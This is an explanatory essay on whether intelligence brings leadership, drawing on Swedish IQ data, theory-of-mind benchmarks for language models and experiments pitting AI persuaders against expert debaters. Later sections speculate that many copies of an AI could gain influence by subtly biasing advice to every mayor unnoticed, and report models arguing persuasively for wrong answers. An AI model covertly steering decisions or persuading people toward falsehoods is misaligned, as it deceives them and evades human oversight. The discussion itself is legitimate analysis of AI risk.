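*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses the test scores of men born from 1951 to 1980. Most took the test at 18, before university could affect their scores, and they had reason to try hard because better scores led to more rewarding postings. The written test covered problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical questions, and the researchers treat the result as an IQ score.

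Scores run from 1 to 9. The middle 20% of men get a 5, the next 17% a 6, the next 12% a 7, the next 7% an 8 and the top 4% a 9, with the same pattern below 5. Each point equals about half a standard deviation, or seven to eight IQ points.

A psychologist also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential on another scale from 1 to 9. The rating combined social maturity, perseverance, initiative and emotional stability. The psychologist had already seen the cognitive score, so the two scores aren't fully independent, but they correlate at only 0.34.

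The table gives the averages for men in several occupations in 2011. The IQ column is a rough conversion, based on a population average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

| | Cognitive score | Rough IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 |
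| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |

Leaders score above average on intelligence tests, and those with more important positions score higher. The average score for chief executives of large companies is higher than the scores of about 80% of Swedish men, and the average for doctors is higher than the scores of about 89%.

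Councillors' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so family background doesn't explain most of the politicians' advantage. The figures cover only men in one country, and a man's score at 18 may be a poor measure of his abilities at 50.

### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman reproduce the cognitive scores to support their view that intelligence has diminishing returns in leadership. They first argue that the further ahead people try to predict, the more the outcome depends on chance and on what many other people do, until even a very sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb.

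Engineers, lawyers and doctors mostly make decisions over time spans short enough that more analysis still helps, whereas heads of companies and governments set strategy for years ahead, so extra intelligence should help them less. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on tests like this one, about three standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish leaders' scores are clearly lower than that.

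They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people could check its reasoning. An AI chief executive whose strategy was too complicated to explain would need the board's blind trust, which they think a sensible board wouldn't give.

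The division into short-range and long-range jobs is less clear than the essay suggests. One reader replied that scientists often follow very long programmes. The mathematician Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Perelman later completed. Many companies aim to do well next quarter, and many politicians aim to win the next election. A chief executive also needn't predict the next ten years if she can revise her plan every month. If a long strategy consists of many short decisions with visible results, better analysis could help with each.

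### Average scores and the returns to intelligence

The Swedish averages don't measure how much intelligence helps in a job, because they don't compare more and less intelligent people doing the same work. An occupation's average score depends largely on who wants to enter it and who gets in. Mayors don't have to pass an exam to take office, but Swedish universities admit students on their school grades, so a medical course with many applicants will take people who do well on tests, whether or not that makes them better doctors.

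Doctors scored higher than mayors on both tests, including the one for leadership. Many of them could probably have gone far in politics but preferred medicine. Pay doesn't explain who enters local politics, because most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and earn money only for the meetings they attend. Dal Bó and colleagues found that even in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably more intelligent than the average citizen of their municipality. They infer that many people enter politics because they care about it. We can't tell from the scores of people who stay out of politics how well they would have led.

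Barak and Edelman admit that companies might do better with more intelligent chief executives, but they think that companies paying such high salaries would already have hired them. Heads of large Swedish companies did earn three times as much as doctors, but the argument assumes that boards can tell who will do well. Barak and Edelman themselves say that evaluations of chief executives are controversial, and that Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT. If boards can't easily recognize a good chief executive, they can't reliably pay for the qualities that the job requires.

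Their copy of the table also leaves out the leadership scores. Academic economists score higher than the heads of large companies on the cognitive test but much lower on leadership, 5.9 against 6.8. The heads of large companies are above the population average by similar amounts on both, 0.84 and 0.88 standard deviations. We would expect this if people need several qualities, including intelligence, to reach the top.

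Such a pattern can arise without diminishing returns. Suppose the heads of large companies are the top one in a thousand men on whatever mixture of qualities gets people there. On a bell curve, the top thousandth average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. If this mixture had a correlation of only 0.25 with intelligence, the same formula as for IQ and social skill would put these men's average intelligence at the observed 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 113, even though every extra IQ point helped as much as the one before.

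Research on leadership in general gives a similar correlation. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after allowing for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. They say this is considerably lower than researchers had thought. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that such reviews took one trait at a time. Personality traits had correlations of about the same size, so we can't tell from these reviews how much intelligence adds to predictions based on personality.

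Barak and Edelman are therefore right that intelligence isn't the main factor in who becomes a leader. Their claim that intelligence has diminishing returns needs other evidence, and one line of research suggests that the returns can even become negative.

### Why a leader might be too intelligent for the group

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed four models of how intelligence affects a person's influence in a group. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain them as a series in which each model adds an assumption to the last:

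1. People accept someone as a leader if that person is better at solving problems than they are. Influence then depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader. It keeps rising with IQ, but more and more slowly.
2. People must also understand the leader, and they can't if the gap is more than about one standard deviation. Only those who are less intelligent by up to that much count as followers.
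3. Members who are more intelligent than the leader will criticize and compete, so their share counts against the leader.
4. Groups differ in average intelligence, so the best IQ for a leader depends on the group.

The table shows this calculation for a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16. All figures are percentages of the group.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent than the leader | Less intelligent but able to understand | More intelligent than the leader | Able to understand minus more intelligent |
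|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 34 | 50 | −16 |
| 108 | 69 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| 116 | 84 | 34 | 16 | 18 |
| 119 | 88 | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| 124 | 93 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 140 | 99 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The last column is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − (1 − Φ(z)), where Φ(z) is the share of the group below a leader who is z standard deviations above its mean. This is highest when z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is an IQ of 119 in a group with an average of 100 and 129 in a group with an average of 110. A physicist whom the general public can't follow might therefore do well as the head of a physics department.

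The sharp fall at high IQs depends on the second assumption, that leaders can't just simplify what they say. According to the theory, a leader who simplifies will seem condescending to some members and unsophisticated to others. This is plausible for a speech to the whole group, but less so for private conversations, where a leader can explain the same plan differently to each person.

### The test on middle managers

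Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on middle managers, mostly at multinational companies. They had ratings for 379 managers, but only 171 of them had intelligence scores, which came from a 12-minute test. About eight people rated each manager anonymously. Most raters were subordinates, and the rest were colleagues and the manager's boss. The company's personnel office chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends.

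The researchers assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, they found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The difference between 120 and 124 was within sampling error. The curve appeared for eight of ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with good leaders. The researchers had also predicted that managers near the peak would be the least prone to bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but found no such effect.

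The evidence for a fall after the peak comes from few people. Based on the reported average and spread of scores, about 38 of the 171 managers would have scored above 120 and about ten above 130. Removing the one possible outlier didn't weaken the result. All the managers took the test in English, although most came from countries where English isn't the main language at home, so those with weaker English may have scored below their real ability.

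Another limit is that the study measured people's opinions of their managers rather than the managers' results. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ would be less of a problem in a strategic role, where people judge a leader mainly on results. He and his co-authors expect the peak to come at a higher IQ for chief executives, or perhaps not to exist. Barak and Edelman hold nearly the opposite view, that extra intelligence helps least in long-range strategy.

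### Intelligence and success in office

Presidents have strategic roles, and historians have had ample time to judge their results. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, describes how one research team took descriptions of 39 American presidents from biographical works and removed all identifying details. Other raters then marked which adjectives applied to each man. The presidents' scores on a cluster of traits Simonton calls "Intellectual Brilliance" correlated at 0.56 with 846 experts' ratings of their performance.

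This is much higher than 0.27, but it is for a cluster of traits that "wide interests", "artistic" and "inventive" all define better than "intelligent" does. The biographers also knew how each presidency had turned out, and may have been readier to call a successful president insightful. Removing the names afterwards can't correct for that. There may be a similar bias in ordinary research on leaders, where Judge and colleagues found that intelligence as perceived by others correlated more strongly with leadership than written test scores did.

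The link between brilliance and performance, if it is real, concerns how presidents use power and may not extend to how they win it. Antonakis and colleagues mention earlier research in which the brightest presidents had the narrowest election victories. Monarchs, by contrast, mostly inherit their position. Simonton reports a correlation of 0.67 between rated intelligence and leadership among 342 European monarchs, although the raters knew whom they were rating.

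### Other sources of power

A leader whom everyone understands still needs people's trust. Patel's example is Donald Trump, whose authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

Much of this power belongs to the position. Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workers, and a mayor who loses an election loses control of the municipality's share. Left-wing parties governed 73% of municipalities in 1998 and 41% in 2006. Many of their mayors must have lost office in between even though their intelligence hadn't declined, and some probably lost only because voters turned against their party.

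Money matters more for some kinds of power than for others. Swedish candidates for local office need very little money, and the incomes of councillors' fathers match those of the population almost exactly. The fathers of large companies' chief executives were much richer than average. The engineer Richard Trevithick, one of Patel's examples, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

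Finally, people have to want power to reach public office or the top jobs in business, and many of the most intelligent people prefer research or medicine.

These explanations have different implications for AI. Simonton's peak may not apply to a system that talks to people one at a time and can adjust its language to each of them. People can refuse to give an AI trust or an official position, however clever it is, though it might earn some trust by being useful for years. It could also earn money that way, if its owners let it keep any. An AI's ambition depends on what its training leads it to pursue, so we can't rely on it to lack ambition just because many brilliant people do.

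### An AI with a leader's skills, in many copies

None of this evidence about humans shows that an AI couldn't lead well. Patel doubts that training in coding brings power, but he accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives. If developers trained a system on negotiation and management rather than coding, we couldn't use the scores of Swedish economists to predict how well it would lead.

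One of Patel's readers adds that an AI wouldn't have to act alone. A human leader depends on thousands of people with their own skills and aims, and must spend a lot of time coordinating them. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one system might share a goal from the start. They could also talk to every employee of a company in the same week, which no chief executive has time to do.

Copying an AI system lets it do more work but doesn't give it more authority. A thousand copies of a candidate would still need people to vote for them, and if one copy is caught lying, people have reason to distrust the rest. The copies would also share blind spots. Patel himself expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. He compares this to Britain's rise, which owed a lot to having many people like Trevithick, though Trevithick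 himself gained little.

An AI that runs as many copies could also have influence without holding office. Barak and Edelman would let AI advise leaders as long as humans make the final decisions. But one system could advise the mayors of all 290 Swedish municipalities at once. Even if each mayor could reject its advice, a slight bias in its recommendations could affect the whole country without any mayor noticing a pattern.

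## Language models on tests of understanding other minds

An AI that advised mayors or ran a company would have to work out what people believe and want. Researchers can test part of this ability with the kind of questions they put to children. They can also use these tests to check whether gains in one area carry over to another. Developers have recently made language models much better at mathematics and programming, and if that came from a gain in general ability, the same models should also have become better at questions about other minds.

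Much of the gain came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

### Reasoning models on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three benchmarks, each a fixed set of multiple-choice questions.

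The HiToM benchmark tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. In one of its stories, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper. Sophia puts the pepper in a blue bottle and leaves. Lily then moves it to a green pantry and leaves, and Alexander moves it to a blue suitcase. A simple question is where the pepper really is (the suitcase). A harder one is where Sophia thinks it is (the bottle), and a much harder one is where Alexander thinks Lily thinks Sophia thinks it is (also the bottle). The hardest questions involve four nested beliefs. For this story, the answer must be chosen from a list of fifteen places.

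ToMATO has questions about conversations, such as how a man feels when he tells a friend that something is obviously bothering him. ToMBench has stories about a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without long reasoning and then with it.

| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) → o3 (2025) | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
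| GPT-4o (2024) → o4-mini (2025) | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) → DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025), reasoning off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025), reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Scores were higher with reasoning in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lower in all five on ToMATO, and mixed on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and code doesn't fully carry over to theory of mind.

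The word "fully" is fair, but most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on mathematics. The Qwen3 rows compare one model with itself, so the difference shows only the effect of writing out the reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 are separate products that may differ in many ways. The DeepSeek pair is the closest to a clean test, because the company built V3 and R1 from the same base model and R1 is clearly better at mathematics and code. R1 scored about four points higher than V3 on ToMBench, three points lower on ToMATO and more than fourteen points lower on HiToM, which is little evidence of transfer.

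Reasoning helped more with some kinds of question than with others. On ToMBench's belief questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3% with reasoning on, and R1 scored 90.2% to V3's 81.2%. On questions about desires, R1 did slightly worse than V3, and Qwen3-32B did worse with reasoning on than off. This may be because a belief question often depends on who saw what, which makes it a bit like a logic puzzle, whereas a desire question depends on knowing what people tend to want.

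### When more reasoning lowers the score

OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning o3 does. On HiToM, Gong and colleagues found that o3 got 83.8% right at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest, which suggests that a little reasoning was better than a lot. This isn't evidence that no reasoning would be best, because o3 did better than GPT-4o even at the highest setting. On the other two benchmarks, the setting made hardly any difference.

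R1 shows the same problem. Its wrong answers on HiToM mostly came after very long reasoning, peaking at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. On questions with four nested beliefs, it got 19.6% right, while V3 got 60.8%.

Gong and colleagues explain this by how much a model can check its work. In mathematics it can check its intermediate steps, so longer work brings it closer to the answer. A social problem offers less to check against, so a model that keeps going may abandon a correct first answer. This is plausible for real conversations, but it fits these results badly. Extra reasoning did the most harm on HiToM, whose stories are the most like logic puzzles, with a definite answer at every step. ToMATO's conversations are far more ambiguous, yet extra reasoning made almost no difference to o3 on them.

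Another possible explanation for R1's errors is that some of its responses were cut off. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for every model whose settings allowed it. In English, that is very roughly 8,000 characters, about the length at which R1's errors cluster. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, even if it was reasoning well. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or whether the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning.

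In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, and its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The model may have done better because it no longer had time to overthink, or because it now always gave an answer.

The list of options also seems to cause trouble. Gong and colleagues removed the options from HiToM, so the models had to name the place themselves. R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Their examples of written reasoning suggest why. A reasoning model given the options often tried to justify each one, but without them it followed the story from the beginning and worked out who had seen what.

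Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, found more evidence of this habit, which they call answer-driven backfilling. R1 and Qwen3-8B often mentioned the answer options even in the first quarter of their reasoning. In one story, a robot that has always lived underground and has never seen the sky or a human starts to spin on the spot. The question is what it might be imitating, and the options are a cloud, a planet, a dancer and a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. The robot could have seen only the mushroom. Qwen3-8B chose the dancer, apparently because the story compares the robot's movements to a dancer's.

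Wu and colleagues checked 80 cases by hand and found that a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to get the right answer often did so despite errors in its intermediate steps. A high score can therefore come from cues in the question, much as the horse Clever Hans answered sums correctly by picking up cues from his questioner.

Still, the evidence that answer options do harm is limited to HiToM. In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues withheld the options until a model had finished reasoning. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many answers are reasonable and the model's own answer might not be on the list. Without a list of fifteen places to go through, a model may also write less and so be less likely to hit the token limit.

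### Reasoning and small changes to a story

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They built on a 2023 finding that GPT-3 could pass simple theory-of-mind tests but failed after changes that seem trivial to people. They wrote 14 new items with such changes and gave them to several models, including GPT-5 (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude. Claude was the only model they could run both with and without reasoning.

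In one item, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label on it. Then he looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in himself. Over all 14 items, Claude earned the equivalent of full marks on 10 items with reasoning and on 7 without.

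De Haan and colleagues think reasoning made Claude more reliable at finding answers it was already capable of, rather than giving it a new ability to understand minds. Claude's correction about the shoe box supports this. Claude did equally well with and without reasoning on a set of ordinary stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, where nobody had tried to mislead the models.

Even when they reasoned, the models fell for some of the tricks. In one pair of items, Lin moves a flower while Adu is at school, but the flower lies on top of the furniture, not inside it, so Adu would see it as soon as he came back. Every model got these items completely wrong. Claude went through the events one at a time, called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the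 scene. Claude's answer also fits the rule "people look where they last put things", which a model could easily pick up from the many versions of the Sally and Anne story in its training text.

The two papers can both be right, because they test different things. The problem about Jake's box needs one extra check, which even brief reasoning provides. A HiToM question with four stacked beliefs needs many steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete five steps without an error about 90% of the time, but fifty steps only about 36% of the time.

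Gong and colleagues' own results fit this reading. When they asked V3, which isn't a reasoning model, to work step by step, it reasoned at moderate length and its HiToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%. They also found that Qwen3-32B's two modes often solved different problems. On the questions with four stacked beliefs, it got 107 right with reasoning and 97 without, but only 58 in both modes. Choosing the better mode for each question would have given 146 correct answers.

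Neither paper settles how much reasoning is best. The favourable one relies on 14 items and a single model that the researchers could switch between modes, and the unfavourable one may have cut some answers short. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Larger models and true beliefs

Another rough way to vary a model's general ability is to change its size. Researchers measure size by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models from the same family usually do better on most kinds of task.

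Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models that anyone can download on 192 short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character sees the move in half the stories, but is away during it in the other half and so has a false belief about where the object is. Each story stops in the middle of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared how likely each model was to continue with each of the two places.

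Models scored about eight percentage points higher for every tenfold increase in parameters. The best model tested got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 because outsiders can't check how companies made them. The result therefore doesn't show that the best models overall do worse than people.

But an overall percentage can hide differences between how models handle true and false beliefs. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on the same 192 stories and looked at the two kinds of belief separately. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The table gives the percentages for OLMo 2, a family of models released in 2024 and 2025, before the models were trained to follow instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had searched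 the family's training data and found none of the test stories.

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get the book from the…" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks the book is in the…" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get the book from the…" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks the book is in the…" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
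| Average of the four | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

The average rises steadily. But on true beliefs alone, the largest model gets about 55% right and the smallest about 76%.

A model that just followed the rule about where people last put things would get every false-belief item right and every true-belief item wrong. On a benchmark with only false-belief items, the change from the smallest OLMo 2 to the largest would look like a leap in social understanding. Assuming that people are mistaken would also be a bad habit in everyday life, because most of what they believe about their surroundings is true.

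Much of the trouble seems to come from the word "thinks". People tend to write "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they aren't sure the shop is open, or know that it isn't. If they knew it was open, they would be more likely to write "Alex knows the shop is open". A model that has learned this pattern will associate "thinks" with the character being wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea by subtracting a pattern in one OLMo 2 model's internal activity that went with the "thinks" wording. The model then did better on true beliefs and worse on false ones.

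Trott and colleagues found that the "thinks" wording also made people more likely to answer as if the character was mistaken. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. But people were much better than any of the models at taking into account whether the character had seen the move. The models had learned how people use the word "thinks" better than they had learned to track who knows what.

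Extra reasoning can change a model's scores in the same way as extra size. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results for o3-mini (2025) on a different set of stories. As the model's reasoning effort went from low to high, its score on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64.0%. But o1 (2024) improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%.

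### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A person who knows that a friend is allergic to nuts can still forget this when choosing a cake. Language models have a similar weakness. Here is an invented example:

1. A carton of milk in a supermarket has gone sour, although the date on it is fine. Priya picks it up and walks to the till. Does she know that the milk is sour? (No.)
2. What will she do next, pay for the milk or ask for another carton? (Pay for it.)
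3. She pays for it. Was that a reasonable thing to do? (Yes.)

A model may get question 1 right and then get question 2 wrong by answering that Priya will ask for another carton, because that is what people do with sour milk. To get question 2 right, it has to work out, without being asked, what Priya knows and use that to predict what she will do. Question 3 can go wrong in the same way, since buying sour milk sounds foolish to anyone who forgets that Priya couldn't tell it was sour.

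A benchmark called SimpleToM tests for this gap. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 74% on it, o3 76% and GPT-4o 67%. When the models were apparently given the character's mental state, GPT-5 scored 99%, o3 97% and GPT-4o only 74%. So GPT-5 almost always uses a belief correctly when it is supplied, and most of its mistakes come from failing to take into account what the character knows. The newer models are far better than GPT-4o at drawing conclusions from a supplied belief, but only a little better at using beliefs without that help.

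*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of research mostly on older models, describes the same weakness more broadly. Newer models can solve many standard theory-of-mind tests but still have trouble predicting behaviour, making social judgments and acting sensibly on what they understand.

The nurse who has to stop a surgeon must first model him, then predict what he will do, and then get him to act differently. Most benchmark questions test only the first step, and SimpleToM also tests the second. None of them requires the language model to change what anyone does, whereas experiments on persuasion do.

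### What a little social training does

Practice on social problems might build social skill if general ability doesn't reliably do so. Wu and colleagues wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions, designed so that obvious shortcuts would fail. People got nearly 90% right. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 got less than 61%, although they had reached 87% and 88% on an easier test.

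The researchers then trained two small versions of Qwen3, with four and eight billion parameters, on 700 of these questions. They rewarded the models for correct answers and for reasoning that was short, stuck to the evidence in the story and went in order from noticing social cues to choosing a response. The larger model's average score on eight social benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. GPT-5 averaged 69.6%, or 72.3% when asked to reason step by step.

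On SimpleToM, the same small model improved from 62% to 97%. Wu and colleagues also trained a version with rewards mainly for correct answers, and it averaged 70.0%, so most of the overall gain didn't require the elaborate rewards.

This is some of the best evidence here for the learning claim, because the model was trained on only seven hundred questions. However, it had earlier been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so this training may mostly have taught it to use what it had already learned. All eight benchmarks are also multiple choice, so part of the gain may come from getting better at that format. The gains were uneven, and the score on a benchmark of everyday social common sense rose only from 77.3% to 77.5%.

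### Scores on an emotional intelligence test

Wu and colleagues also tested models on EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence. GPT-5 and o3 both got 80%, GPT-4o 77% and DeepSeek-R1 74%. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 67% to 64% and Qwen3-8B's from 65% to 59%. GPT-5 was only about three points ahead of GPT-4o, which is much weaker at math, and reasoning doesn't seem to have helped the Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues don't give human scores, so these figures can't show whether the models are better than people at judging emotions.

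Even a score well above the human average would be hard to interpret, because the right answers on such tests usually reflect consensus rather than what anyone actually felt. Language models learn by predicting what people write, which should make them good at guessing the conventional answer. A person who knows that answer has probably also dealt with upset friends and angry colleagues, whereas a model can get full marks without ever having found out whether its advice made someone feel better. These tests add little to predictions of people's job performance, and there is even less reason to expect them to predict how well a model handles real people.

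### Is there a general factor in models?

Researchers can look for something like g in models as well as in people. If one factor accounts for scores on both social and non-social benchmarks, a model's high score in mathematics is at least some evidence that it will score high on theory of mind.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 downloadable models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets on pragmatics, which is understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. For example, someone who says "it's cold in here" may want you to close the window. Models that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68.

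This could simply reflect size, since larger models did better on both. So Tsvilodub and colleagues took each model's size and type into account, and found that theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did. This suggests that the two social skills share something beyond a good command of language. Scores on the three benchmarks in the first table are also correlated (from 0.42 to 0.72), but these correlations are very uncertain because they come from only nine models, several of them closely related.

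None of this shows that the common factor extends to mathematics or code. It probably does to some extent when models differ greatly in size, because a model with 72 billion parameters will beat one with half a billion on nearly everything. Similarly, arithmetic and social skill would correlate strongly in a class of children aged 5 to 15, because the older children are better at both. It wouldn't follow that extra arithmetic lessons would improve a child's social skill.

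For AI, the more important question is what happens to an existing model's social skill when a developer trains it to be better at mathematics and code. A correlation across models of very different sizes can't answer this question. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 come much closer to that situation. R1, which is better at mathematics, scored higher than V3 on one social benchmark and lower on two.

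## AI against expert human persuaders in conversation

A language model can work out what someone knows without changing anyone's mind. To measure social influence, researchers have to record what people believe or do after talking to a model. They also need human persuaders for comparison, and the result depends heavily on which humans they choose.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, point out that earlier studies often compared AI with people who had little reason to try, because they earned nothing for succeeding or as little as 50 cents for each person they persuaded. For their experiment, they recruited 1,242 Americans and made some quiz takers and others persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers, such as whether the first man to swim the English Channel was named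 Ederle. Most quiz takers discussed the questions in a text chat, either with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer on some questions and for the wrong one on others.

Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers. Quiz takers scored higher and earned more when it argued for correct answers, and scored lower and earned less when it argued for wrong ones. But the human persuaders had no special training, and only the most successful got a bonus, of £10. People may also give up an answer much more easily than a political opinion, since few care about questions such as who first swam the Channel.

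### The 2026 experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, chose much stronger opponents and political questions. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They ran four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a session went like this:

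1. The participant rates a policy from 0 to 100. One policy was to abolish the UK's two-child limit on benefits, even if that raises welfare spending.
2. Software pairs the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control. Nobody tells the participant whether the partner is human.
3. The two take turns writing messages, for up to ten turns. The participant can leave after the second.
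4. The participant rates the policy again.

In the control condition, participants chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. People's answers can change between two ratings even if nobody tries to persuade them, so the researchers counted only the shift beyond this group's.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a representative sample of British people from a recruitment website. The second was roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. The third was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters also chose the ten policies by voting for those they expected to argue best. The fourth group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

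Every group except the ordinary people competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The table gives the average results in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Basic hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in attitude | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
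| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Compared with the control chat, conversations with the AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points and conversations with debaters by about 8. The AI was more persuasive on all ten policies. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, perhaps because their ratings had more room to rise.

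To check whether any individuals were more persuasive than the AI, the researchers estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was. The highest estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was four points below the AI's average. These estimates are rough, because each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations and the researchers adjusted for luck by pulling each estimate towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but luck alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

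The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had practised for three hours. The canvassers' long experience of asking people for money in person apparently gave them little advantage in arguing about policy in writing. Skill can fail to transfer between two kinds of persuasion, as well as between mathematics and persuasion.

### Coaching the debaters

Good chess players have learned from the programs that beat them, so debaters might learn from AI too. Hackenburg's team invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and look through their own earlier conversations. For each conversation, they could see how far they had shifted the other person's views and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

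When they tried again, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more claims that someone could check. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

### Slowing the AI to human speed

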